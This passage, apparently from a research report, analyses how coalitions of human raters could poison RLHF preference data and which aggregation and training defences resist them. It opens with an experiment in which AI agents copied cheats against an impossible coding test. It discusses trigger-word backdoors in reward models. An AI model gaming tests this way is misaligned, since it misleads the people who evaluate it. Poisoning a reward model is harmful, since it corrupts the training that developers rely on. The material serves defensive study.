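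Three details limit how far this result applies to raters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so whether cheating spreads depends on the model. In the networks, cheating also didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. And the agents were programming against an impossible test, whereas a rater can always click on an answer. The result applies most directly to panels of AI judges that can read each other's verdicts. For human raters, it is only a reason to run the same experiment.

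One of Vaid's controls gives a reason for caution about relying on isolation. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents in teams whose shared record was still empty cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. The organiser's careless sentence had much the same kind of effect as a bad example from a teammate, and it reached every agent at once.

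Contact can also spread honesty. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents kept quiet. Human raters who talk to one another might notice that a manager has told several of them to favour the same brand, which no isolated rater could discover. LaPlante and Silberman describe a forum that workers own and govern. They hope it will build trust and lead to better work, but offer no measurements.

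Contact between raters also protects them. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association organises workers for better pay and mental health care, Koebler reports. Workers on Google's projects at Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising. A developer who forbade raters to talk would remove that protection, and would probably drive the conversation to private groups where outsiders couldn't see it. The developer can get most of the statistical benefit of a ban by hiding each rater's verdict from the others until they have all voted on that comparison, while leaving them free to discuss everything else.

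## How many independent raters does robustness require?

The number of independent raters needed depends on the share of the rater pool an attacker controls, how often honest raters would agree without an attack, how the developer assigns raters to comparisons, and what kind of attack the developer wants to defend against. If a coalition controls 5% of the pool, five raters per comparison are plenty when honest raters always agree, but about thirty are needed when honest raters are right only three times in four.

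### When honest raters always agree

Suppose every comparison has a clearly better answer. Honest raters always pick it, and coalition members always pick the other one. The developer draws raters at random and trains only on the majority verdict. With one rater per comparison, a coalition with a share c of the pool wins a fraction c of the comparisons. With three raters, it needs at least two of them. All three belong to the coalition with probability c³, and exactly two do with probability 3c²(1 − c), which together come to

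3c² − 2c³

With five raters, the coalition needs three, and the sum is

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵

A coalition with 5% of the pool therefore wins 5% of comparisons when each has one rater, 0.73% when each has three and 0.12% when each has five. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, that is 2,125, 308 and 49 comparisons respectively. The 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr needed 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5%, to spoil a reward model's judgement of prompts containing the trigger. By that standard, three raters per comparison are slightly too few and five are enough.

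Larger coalitions require many more raters:

| Coalition's share of the pool | Raters per comparison needed to keep its wins below 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 39 |
| 50% or more | No number is enough |

The 0.5% line is only a rough guide. It applies to the reward model, and the finished chatbot gave harmful answers only when about 5% of comparisons were poisoned. The attacker in that experiment also chose the content of the poisoned comparisons, whereas here the coalition wins whichever comparisons draw enough of its members, and many of those will be about subjects it doesn't care about. Both differences make 0.5% too strict. But the damage may depend on the number of bad comparisons rather than their share, in which case adding honest data wouldn't reduce it. With 425,000 comparisons and five raters each, the coalition would still win about 490,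 more than twice the 212.

The developer also has to train on the majority verdict to get these figures. If it trains on each vote as a separate row, 5% of the rows still come from the coalition, though honest votes on the same pairs of answers now count against them.

### When honest raters disagree

It is plausible that an honest rater is right about 75% of the time. Two such raters with independent errors would agree on 62.5% of comparisons (0.75² + 0.25²), which is close to the 63% agreement in Anthropic's 2022 project.

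Three such raters reach the wrong majority verdict on 15.6% of comparisons. An attacker who replaces one of them and always votes for the worse answer doesn't control a majority, but the verdict is then wrong whenever either of the other two raters errs. This raises the error rate to 43.8%.

A coalition with 5% of the pool has no member on most panels of three, so its average effect is smaller. Any one vote is wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or 28.75%. The resulting majority verdicts are:

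| Raters per comparison | Wrong verdicts without a coalition | Wrong verdicts with a 5% coalition | Added by the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 28.8% | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 15.6% | 20.0% | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 10.4% | 14.7% | 4.3 points |
| 11 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 3.1 points |
| 31 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |

Going from one rater to three or five improves the verdicts overall, but the coalition adds slightly more errors than it does with one rater. A larger panel is more likely to include a coalition member, and one member can decide the result when the honest raters split evenly. The coalition's contribution falls below half a point only at 31 raters, and even 31 may be too few if honest raters make the same errors.

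So the reassuring figures of 0.73% and 0.12% hold only for comparisons that honest raters find easy. A coalition that wants to stay hidden has little reason to vote dishonestly on those.

### Drawing the raters from different vendors

How the developer assigns raters matters most when an attacker captures a whole vendor. Suppose four vendors supply equal numbers of raters, an attacker controls one vendor, and three raters judge each comparison by majority vote. If honest raters always agree and all three raters come from the same vendor, the attacker wins 25% of comparisons. If the developer draws the three at random from the whole pool, the attacker wins 15.6%. If the three must come from different vendors, the attacker has at most one vote on any comparison and wins none.

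This looks like a strong argument for a rule that requires separate vendors, but the benefit shrinks when honest raters make mistakes:

| How the developer picks the three raters | Wrong verdicts if honest raters are always right | If they are right 90% of the time | If they are right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one vendor | 25.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| At random from the pool | 15.6% | 24.8% | 40.7% |
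| From three different vendors | 0% | 15.0% | 36.7% |

If honest raters are right 75% of the time, drawing three raters from three different vendors gives the same error rate as drawing all three from one. With four equal vendors, one of them captured, requiring separate vendors gives the captured vendor one vote on three quarters of the comparisons instead of all three votes on one quarter. Honest raters' mistakes make that one vote decisive often enough to cancel out the benefit. The break-even accuracy is 75% for three or more equal vendors. Below it, requiring separate vendors raises the error rate, at least if the attacker votes dishonestly every time.

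The rule also works only if no more than one vendor is captured. If the attacker controls two of the four vendors and honest raters always agree, the attacker wins half the comparisons under all three methods.

Conference peer review has used similar assignment rules, and researchers have measured their drawbacks in that setting. Computer science conferences commonly give each paper three reviewers, so two dishonest reviewers can probably overrule the third. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm that keeps reviewers from the same group, such as an institution or a region, off the same paper. They tested it on data from a 2018 machine learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers.

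Their algorithm first limited every reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper to 50%, which kept 90.8% of the best possible match between reviewers' expertise and the papers. Separating groups of 15 reviewers then caused no further loss, and even with three groups of 811 the assignment kept 99.1% of the quality it had under the 50% limit. The researchers had to form the groups at random because the data didn't include institutions. Colleagues at a real institution often share a specialism, so separating them might lower the match quality more. For ordinary chatbot ratings the loss should be small, since most raters can judge most prompts.

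Keeping raters from the same vendor or country apart is computationally easy because each rater belongs to exactly one group. Jecmen and colleagues proved that the general problem, in which the organiser may keep any pair of reviewers apart, is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Social circles resemble this harder problem, since a rater's friends needn't be friends with one another. Xing and Brian (2026) point out in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that colluders who recruit one another online share no institution, so checking affiliations can't keep them apart.

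Some developers use several raters but only one vendor. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset, the developers asked Scale AI to have three to five people judge each comparison. This helps protect against careless raters, but someone who had captured Scale's management could have controlled every vote.

### Can training make dishonesty pointless?

A developer could also combine preferences in a way that gives raters no reason to lie. Economists call a voting rule strategyproof if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether RLHF can have this property.

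In their model, each of k raters values certain features of an answer, and the developer wants the chatbot that satisfies the raters most on average. One of their examples, with names added for the features, has two raters. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the developer picks A. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to them. A's total drops to 0.5, so the developer picks B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and rater 2 gets 0.

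Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with one existing method, which estimates each rater's preferences separately and then adds them up, a single strategic rater can push average satisfaction from near its maximum to almost zero, however many honest raters there are. In their example, every honest rater has a mild preference about one feature. The strategic rater claims the strongest preference the method allows about a feature nobody cares about, and that claim alone is as strong as all the honest preferences combined. The example is contrived. In an ordinary pipeline, the number of comparisons a rater supplies limits that rater's influence.

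Full protection can make the chatbot much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case do k times worse than the best possible chatbot. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections with three or more options. It shows that a deterministic strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose from a fixed set of at most two options. Suppose there are five raters and the rule always follows the first. That rater values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, for a total of 1, though B would have given 4.99. With a hundred raters, the loss can be a hundredfold. Choosing the rule by lottery doesn't avoid the problem.

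To get around this result, they add an assumption: the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot's answers without affecting the others. Their method then works in three steps:

1. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average.
3. It allows for estimation error by choosing the chatbot that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

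Exaggeration achieves little against a median. If five raters give warmth weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the last rater claims 400. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy choices. With high probability, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

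Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain.

That conflicts with limiting each rater to 50 comparisons, which is far too few to fit a reward model for each person. Adding raters doesn't solve this. The upper bound on the method's distance from the best chatbot has one term that shrinks with the number of raters k, as √(d/k), and another that grows, as k√(d/n). To keep the second term small, n has to grow faster than k². The method may do much better than this bound in practice, but the paper contains only proofs, which assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

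Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences by assuming that each rater reports theirs directly. They prove that two rules are then exactly strategyproof. The first holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only the direction of each rater's preference, which makes exaggeration useless. The second, random dictatorship, draws one rater at random and does what that rater wants. A pipeline with one randomly drawn rater per comparison works much like the second rule, so a coalition with 5% of the pool gets its way on 5% of comparisons.

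### Why these guarantees don't cover coalitions

A strategyproof method gives raters no reason to misreport what they want, but they may still want something harmful. An employee of an infant formula company can honestly report wanting the chatbot to recommend the company's brand, and the method will count that preference like any other.

The definition that Kleine Buening and colleagues use also covers only one rater at a time. It holds everyone else's data fixed and asks whether a single rater could gain by changing their own report, so it doesn't say what happens if two raters change their reports together. Two raters can in fact beat the median by trading votes. Suppose three raters attach these values to a chatbot that plugs a brand of formula and a brand of pram:

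| Rater | Formula plugs | Pram plugs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula company employee | +1 | −0.2 |
| Pram company employee | −0.2 | +1 |
| Honest rater | −1 | −1 |

If all three report truthfully, the median is −0.2 for both kinds of plug, and the chatbot avoids them. Neither employee can gain by misreporting alone. If only the formula employee reported +1 for pram plugs, for example, the chatbot would promote the pram but still not the formula. But if both report +1 for both plugs, the medians become +1 and the chatbot promotes both brands. Each employee gains, because they like their own brand's plug more than they dislike the other's. Here the two employees are a majority, but two out of five raters can make the same trade if one of the three honest raters likes formula plugs and another likes pram plugs. The trade works equally well when raters vote separately on each choice.

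This weakness comes from having more than one feature. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) summarises older results showing that a generalised median withstands both individuals and coalitions when there is a single feature, but that taking a separate median for each of several features withstands only individuals. Switching to another rule is difficult because, with two features, such medians are the only strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike and respond smoothly to their votes.

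Even with a single feature, a coalition can push the median in its own direction. If 5% of raters collude and all report an extremely high weight, the median moves from the 50th percentile of honest reports to the 53rd. At 30% it reaches the 71st, and at 45% the 91st. The resulting change in the weight is small if honest raters mostly agree, but it can be large if their views are spread out.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives conditions under which median-type rules resist coalitions of up to a given size. The ordinary median meets these conditions for any coalition smaller than half the voters. But the result covers only obvious manipulations, roughly those whose benefit the group can see without knowing how the others will vote.

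A median can even help a large coalition if the developer uses it to decide which reports to discard. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated a filter that removes reports far from the median. When half the reports came from dishonest evaluators, the filter kept all 50 of theirs and only ten honest ones, which raised the dishonest share to 83.3%.

Capping each person's influence also limits what a coalition can do. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes rules under which removing any one voter changes a score by at most L, so F malicious voters can change it by at most F × L. With L at 0.01, forty accounts could shift a score by no more than 0.4. This holds even when most of an item's voters are malicious, which can easily happen when each item gets few votes. However, the cap applies to honest voters too, so a score based on few votes can't move far even when the voters are all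 honest and agree.

### How many raters does a reproducible test need?

Researchers who use human ratings to compare models face the related problem of how many people should judge each item so that another team would reach the same conclusion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated different ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between items and raters, based on real datasets about subjects such as toxic comments. In a summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can still be enough if they are divided well, for instance among 80 items with 12 or 13 raters each.

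The best division between items and raters depends on the purpose of the test. If the test only checks how often a model matches the majority opinion, Korn and Welty find that extra items usually help more than extra raters. If it's meant to capture the range of opinion, extra raters help more.

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for the same person rating many items and bringing the same habits to all of them. One of their datasets contains safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people. They simulated a good model and a worse one, randomly changing 30% of the worse model's ratings, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably tell the two apart.

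When the simulation tracked individual raters, the best number of raters per conversation for one measure of the range of opinion rose from 40 to 100, the most the simulation allowed. On a dataset of toxic comments, by contrast, measuring agreement with the majority took the fewest ratings with one rater per comment. But tracking the groups of people who had rated the same batches raised the total needed from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

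These numbers show how many raters it takes to average out chance differences between people, and none of them is a security threshold. If both teams draw their raters from a pool that contains a coalition, the second team will reproduce the first team's distorted result. Eleven raters per item would still be good protection where honest raters agree, but the earlier table shows that a 5% coalition adds 3.1 points of error when honest raters are right only 75% of the time.

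### More raters per comparison, or more comparisons?

Every repeated judgement uses money that could have bought a judgement of something new, and most preference datasets favour new comparisons over repeated judgements. MultiPref is an exception, with four judgements for each of its 10,461 comparisons, from a pool of 227 people. When *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, it kept one of the four judgements at random to imitate typical RLHF data.

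Suppose a developer can afford 42,500 ratings and a coalition holds 5% of the pool:

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons covered | Won by the coalition if honest raters always agree | Wrong verdicts it adds if they are right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,500 | 2,125 | 1,594 |
| 3 | 14,167 | 103 | 626 |
| 5 | 8,500 | 10 | 369 |

When honest raters agree, redundancy reduces both the number and the share of bad comparisons, so it helps against attacks that depend on either. Dilution reduces only the share. Redundancy also reduces the number of bad comparisons when the comparisons are difficult, but mostly because the developer collects fewer comparisons overall.

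The developer gives up coverage in exchange, and a reward model that has seen fewer subjects will probably judge unfamiliar ones less well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence that volume alone helps little. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to its starting data barely improved the reward model. A model trained on 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the full collection, did better than the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The comparison is loose because the 12 million pairs weren't careful single judgements by paid raters, but it suggests that a developer with a large dataset can give up some volume to check part of it twice.

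Human checking was also cheap in that project, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, compared with the $1 to $10 quoted earlier for a single comparison. But fewer than 20 people did all of it over about nine months, so each supplied more than 5% of the human judgements on average, which does little to dilute any one rater's influence.

A developer can get the same result as a majority vote of three raters, for less money, by asking two people first and bringing in a third only if they disagree. The result is always the same because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With a 5% coalition and honest raters who always agree, this takes an average of about 2.1 ratings per comparison. With the same coalition and honest raters who are right 75% of the time, it takes about 2.4. The developer could save more by using single ratings for most subjects and larger panels for those that someone might pay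 to influence, such as medical products or elections, provided it can guess which subjects those are.

### Having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers

In 2022 Anthropic's team had each rater write the prompts for the responses they rated. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these two jobs to different people, and note that the team hadn't explored this because its results were already good.

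Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers is particularly useful against triggers. Suppose a coalition with 5% of the pool puts a trigger word into all of its prompts, or 2,125 in a dataset of 42,500. If its members also rank the answers, all 2,125 comparisons train the reward model to prefer harmful answers when the word appears. If the developer instead sends each prompt to a randomly drawn second person, only about 106 of those prompts reach another member of the coalition, half the 212 from the experiment.

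Honest raters now judge the other 2,019 or so, including prompts that contain the trigger. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, about 29% of the verdicts on triggered prompts will be wrong, compared with 25% elsewhere. A reward model could learn very little about the trigger from such a small difference.

If three people ranked each prompt and honest raters always agreed, the coalition would win only about 15 of its own 2,125 prompts. But most of the benefit comes from the first change, which needs no extra judgements. The second person has to read a prompt they didn't write, which takes a little longer, especially in a long conversation. Some projects already work this way, including HelpSteer2-Preference, which gave its raters ready-made prompts.

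The split protects much less against an attack without a trigger. A coalition that wants to promote a brand of infant formula doesn't need to write any prompts, because honest people will ask about formula anyway.

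## Can a coalition of raters be detected and discounted?

So far, every vote has counted equally. A developer who could tell which raters belong to a coalition could discount their votes and would need far fewer raters per comparison. The votes contain some evidence of who belongs to one, because honest raters tend to agree on the better answer, while members of a coalition agree with one another even when they are wrong.

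The simplest filter drops raters who often disagree with the majority. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political posts on Reddit, had eight Mechanical Turk workers label each post. When agreement fell well below the expected level, the researchers found that several of the busiest workers weren't reading the posts. They dropped anyone who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. Requiring a 98% approval rate had not kept these workers out, because many employers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of poor reviews.

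Filtering out raters who rarely match the majority would do little against a coalition. With only two answers to choose from, even someone who clicks at random matches the majority about half the time. Coalition members can also vote honestly on most subjects. If honest raters match the majority on 80% of comparisons, and 5% of comparisons concern infant formula, a member who always opposes the majority on formula but votes honestly on everything else still matches it on 76% of all comparisons.

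*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated a cruder coalition, whose members all gave the same random label to every task and supplied up to half of all the labels. A weighted vote resisted them better than a simple majority vote did. But a real coalition would probably not answer every task, and would not choose its answers at random.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

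Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. Applied to comparisons, a simplified version of their method works like this:

1. Guess the better answer in each comparison, at first by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, q, as the share of comparisons on which the rater matches the current guesses.
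3. Guess again, giving accurate raters more weight. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by q/(1 − q).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five honest raters judge ten comparisons. Raters 1 and 2 are always right. On the first nine, raters 3, 4 and 5 each make three mistakes that nobody else makes, and all three get the tenth wrong. The majority is right on the first nine and wrong on the tenth. Measured against the majority, raters 1 and 2 look 90% accurate and the others 70%.

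On the tenth comparison, raters 1 and 2 contribute odds of (0.9/0.1)², or 81 to 1, for the better answer. The other three contribute (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, for the worse one. The combined odds are 6.4 to 1 for the better answer, a probability of 86%. In the next round, the estimated accuracies become 98% for raters 1 and 2 and 61% for the other three, and the probability rises above 99%, so the method has corrected the majority without an answer key.

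Now suppose raters 3, 4 and 5 form a coalition. They vote correctly on seven ordinary comparisons and vote together to promote a brand on the other three. Raters 1 and 2 each make one mistake, on different ordinary comparisons.

| Raters | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (honest) | 90% | 60% |
| 3, 4 and 5 (coalition) | 70% | 100% |

The coalition won every vote, so the method takes its members to be perfect and never overrules them. More rounds change nothing.

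Even two colluders out of five can control the outcome when honest raters make mistakes. Suppose all five are right 75% of the time, but two of them always vote together and the other three err independently. The majority sides with the pair unless all three honest raters oppose it, so after the first round each member of the pair looks 88% accurate and each honest rater only 74%. The method then gives the pair's joint vote odds of 57 to 1, against 24 to 1 for the three honest raters combined, and the pair decides every comparison from then on. This happens because the method assumes that raters err independently, so it counts the pair's matching votes as two separate pieces of evidence.

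Correlated errors have a similar effect even when nobody colludes. Kohli tried the method on the panel of nine AI judges described earlier. It was right on 70.7% of the first set of sentence pairs, against 72.0% for a simple majority. It was slightly worse on the second set (77.6% against 77.7%) and equally good on preference comparisons (92.7%). It beat the majority only at choosing the better explanation (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting the judges by their accuracy on known answers raised the 70.7% only to 72.2%, so poor accuracy estimates were not the main problem.

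The method can help with honest but noisy ratings. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the MultiPref dataset and also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. In tests that included no coalition, a Llama model trained with DPO then won 46.6% of its contests on a benchmark of hard prompts, up from 43.7%, while a Qwen model's result fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

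### Looking at who agrees with whom

A developer can also study pairs of raters. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, start from the chance that two raters agree:

1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_jε_k + 2c_jk

Here ε_j and ε_k are the two raters' error rates, and c_jk is the covariance of their errors, which is zero if they err independently. Two raters who each err 25% of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons if their errors are independent. If they always err together, c_jk is 0.1875 and they agree on every comparison.

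The developer knows neither the error rates nor the covariances. With five raters, there are ten pairwise agreement rates to observe, but five error rates and ten covariances to estimate. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that only one solution fits if at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters are right more often than not and err independently of everyone else, even if the rest collude perfectly. This condition allows 48 colluders among 100 raters, but none among five. If exactly half the raters are honest, two solutions can fit the same data, each identifying a different half as honest. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* also assumes that most raters follow the standard model.

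*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents a method that can in principle work even when most raters are adversaries. The method assumes that adversaries don't see the honest raters' answers, and the number of adversaries it can handle depends on what else the developer knows.

Honest raters' errors are less independent than Kleindessner and Awasthi require. In the earlier example, raters err on 20% of ordinary comparisons and 70% of deceptive ones. Two of them would agree on 66% of comparisons, whereas two raters with the same average accuracy but independent errors would agree on 58%. A method that looks for excess agreement could mistake the honest pair for a coalition, although they did not coordinate.

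These methods also need pairs of raters who have judged many of the same comparisons. On real data, Kleindessner and Awasthi used only pairs with at least three or ten tasks in common. In a project with 10,000 raters, a limit of 50 comparisons each, and three raters per comparison, each rater overlaps with at most 100 others, so about 99% of pairs share no comparisons. The limit that keeps each rater's influence small therefore also removes most of the evidence about who votes with whom. Repeatedly grouping the same raters would restore that evidence, but a coalition with a majority in one group would then keep winning that group's comparisons.

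Even when raters share many comparisons, the proven limit on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks slowly. It is inversely proportional to the eighth root of the number of shared comparisons, so halving it requires 256 times as many.

### Adding a few trusted judgements

If fewer than half the raters are honest, the votes alone can't reveal which ones are. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that the dishonest raters can copy the honest raters' pattern of agreement and error but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The two groups then look equally coherent, and telling them apart requires knowing how good some of the items are.

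One solution has the project's manager judge a small random sample of items. Honest raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form one large cluster. If a fifth of the pool is honest, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size, and the manager keeps the one that best matches the judgments on the sample. The manager judges last, so the dishonest raters can't adapt to the trusted answers. The method otherwise assumes that they may collude freely and know exactly how honest raters behave.

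Under the theorem, the work per person doesn't grow with the pool. Let α be the share of honest raters, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the tolerated share of bad items among those kept. Each rater must judge 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager must judge log(1/(αβε))/(βε²), up to constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

With α and β at one half and ε at 10%, the manager judges about 740 items, whether the pool has a thousand raters or a million. But each rater judges 160,000 items. The busiest raters in Anthropic's 2022 project supplied about 6,500 comparisons each. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that better proofs could lower the 160,000 figure, and the formula they hope for would give about 140.

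The bigger obstacle for a chatbot developer is the tolerance, ε. If ε is set to 0.5%, the share of poisoned data that spoiled the reward model in the 2023 trigger experiment, the manager must make more than 500,000 judgements, and the paper shows that this number can't be reduced much when ε is small. A random sample also protects only the average item, while a coalition may care about just a few.

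The developer would learn more from trusted judgements by using them on subjects that someone might pay to influence. For example, an honest rater with 75% accuracy has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of choosing the worse answer in at least eight of ten comparisons about infant formula. But if each rater has seen only one or two such comparisons, the developer can at best compare raters grouped by vendor or country.

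### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses payment to reward honest effort when there is no answer key. One version pays a rater 1 unit for matching a randomly chosen colleague on the same comparison, and deducts 1 unit if the rater's vote on one comparison matches the colleague's vote on a different one. The deduction removes the reward for always clicking "A".

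If honest raters are right 75% of the time and the better answer is equally likely to be A or B, they match on 62.5% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones. They earn the difference, an average of 0.125 units. Two colluders who always choose the longer answer match on every shared comparison. If length is unrelated to quality or position, they match on half of the unrelated ones and earn an average of 0.5 units, four times as much as honest raters, with no effort.

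Random matching helps because a colluder is usually paired with an honest rater and then earns nothing on average. In this example, collusion pays only if the coalition makes up more than a fifth of the pool. But that calculation assumes that raters want to maximise their payoff, as do several of these schemes, according to Steinhardt and colleagues. Someone employed by a formula company may happily give up an eighth of a unit per comparison.

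Paying raters for agreement can also reinforce honest mistakes. If 70% of raters fall for a confident wrong answer, a rater who spots the error matches a colleague only 30% of the time and would earn more by going along with the majority.

### Training that tolerates bad labels

Instead of looking for bad raters, a developer can change the training so that bad labels do less harm. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for random errors. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, the corrected training objective in effect replaces the recorded support for an answer with

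(recorded support − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 73% of honest raters prefer answer A and 20% of all labels flip at random, recorded support for A drops to 63.8%. The formula restores it to 73%. In the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the corrected method clearly beat ordinary DPO.

Against a coalition, the same correction can make the error worse. Suppose the flips are all in comparisons about infant formula, where recorded support for A has dropped from 73% to 27%. The correction lowers it further, to about 12%, because it is designed for random errors, which would make the preference for B look weaker than it is. This fits an earlier finding that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels had hardly any effect on POISONBENCH's attacks.

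In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can corrupt a share ε of the comparisons in any way. In the simplest case, their method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats. If the honest data cover every feature well, the limit on the damage to the finished model is roughly proportional to ε. With thinner coverage, the limit scales with the square root or even the fourth root of ε, so cutting the corrupted share a hundredfold might lower the limit only about threefold.

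A trigger word violates the coverage condition. No honest comparison contains the word, so a reward model can fit the poisoned comparisons perfectly by treating the word as a special case. The method sets aside the comparisons that fit worst, so it removes honest ones instead of poisoned ones. The proofs also assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence against deliberate label flips. It builds on their earlier finding that, in simplified DPO, flipping a given label always shifts training by the same amount. The developer can therefore score each comparison in advance by how much damage flipping its label could do, and remove the K comparisons with the highest scores. The score doesn't depend on which answer won, so the attacker can't change it by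 flipping the label.

The proof limits how far any K flips can push a training step away from the step that clean data would have produced. In its most explicit form the limit is

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

where N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the highest score left after the removal. But K flips can push a step of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is smaller. The explicit limit is therefore worse with the defence than without it, because removing honest comparisons also distorts training. A sharper version of the limit can be lower if the removed comparisons resemble the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments, removal helped most when the flips fell on high-scoring comparisons, which an attacker who knows the rule could avoid.

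### Counting bad labels or bad raters

All of these training guarantees are stated in terms of the number of corrupted labels, not the number of raters in a coalition. To apply them to a coalition, a developer has to limit how many comparisons each rater can label. With a limit of 50, a coalition with 43 accounts can corrupt at most 2,150 comparisons, so K would have to be 2,150.

Recording who holds which preference isn't enough by itself to detect and discount a coalition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several parties, each with its own recorded preference on every comparison. Its guarantees still depend on how many comparisons are corrupted, and two of its three procedures would take too much computation to run.

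Differential privacy, a technique that hides whether any one person's data was used in training, can limit each rater's influence. The developer caps each rater's total effect on the model and adds enough random noise to mask it. Adding one rater's data then multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise.

A coalition of k raters can raise the probability of a given behaviour by a factor of at most e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model would promote a certain brand with a probability of 1% without a coalition. One dishonest rater could raise this to at most 1.1%, ten to 2.7%, and forty to 55%. Lowering ε would tighten these limits, but it requires more noise, which makes the chatbot worse. The guarantee is also much weaker if the developer sets the noise per comparison, because one rater with 50 comparisons then counts as 50 raters.

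| Method | What its guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | No guarantee against coalitions |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Raters: slightly under half may collude |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Raters: most may collude, given trusted judgements |
| Peer prediction | Individual incentives, not coalitions |
| *Provably Robust DPO* | Labels: random flips at a known rate |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels: a known share, corrupted in any way |
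| Yang and colleagues | Labels: a known number of flips |
| Differential privacy | Raters or labels, weakening as their number grows |

### Missing rater identifiers

Estimating a rater's accuracy requires knowing which votes came from the same rater. Many open preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, don't include this information, so outsiders can't check them for coalitions. Huang, Zong and colleagues used a judgement's place in the list as a substitute, so "rater 3" is whoever comes third. The estimated reliability of these substitute raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and training improved. But a coalition's members could be scattered across all six places, and no method could then connect them.

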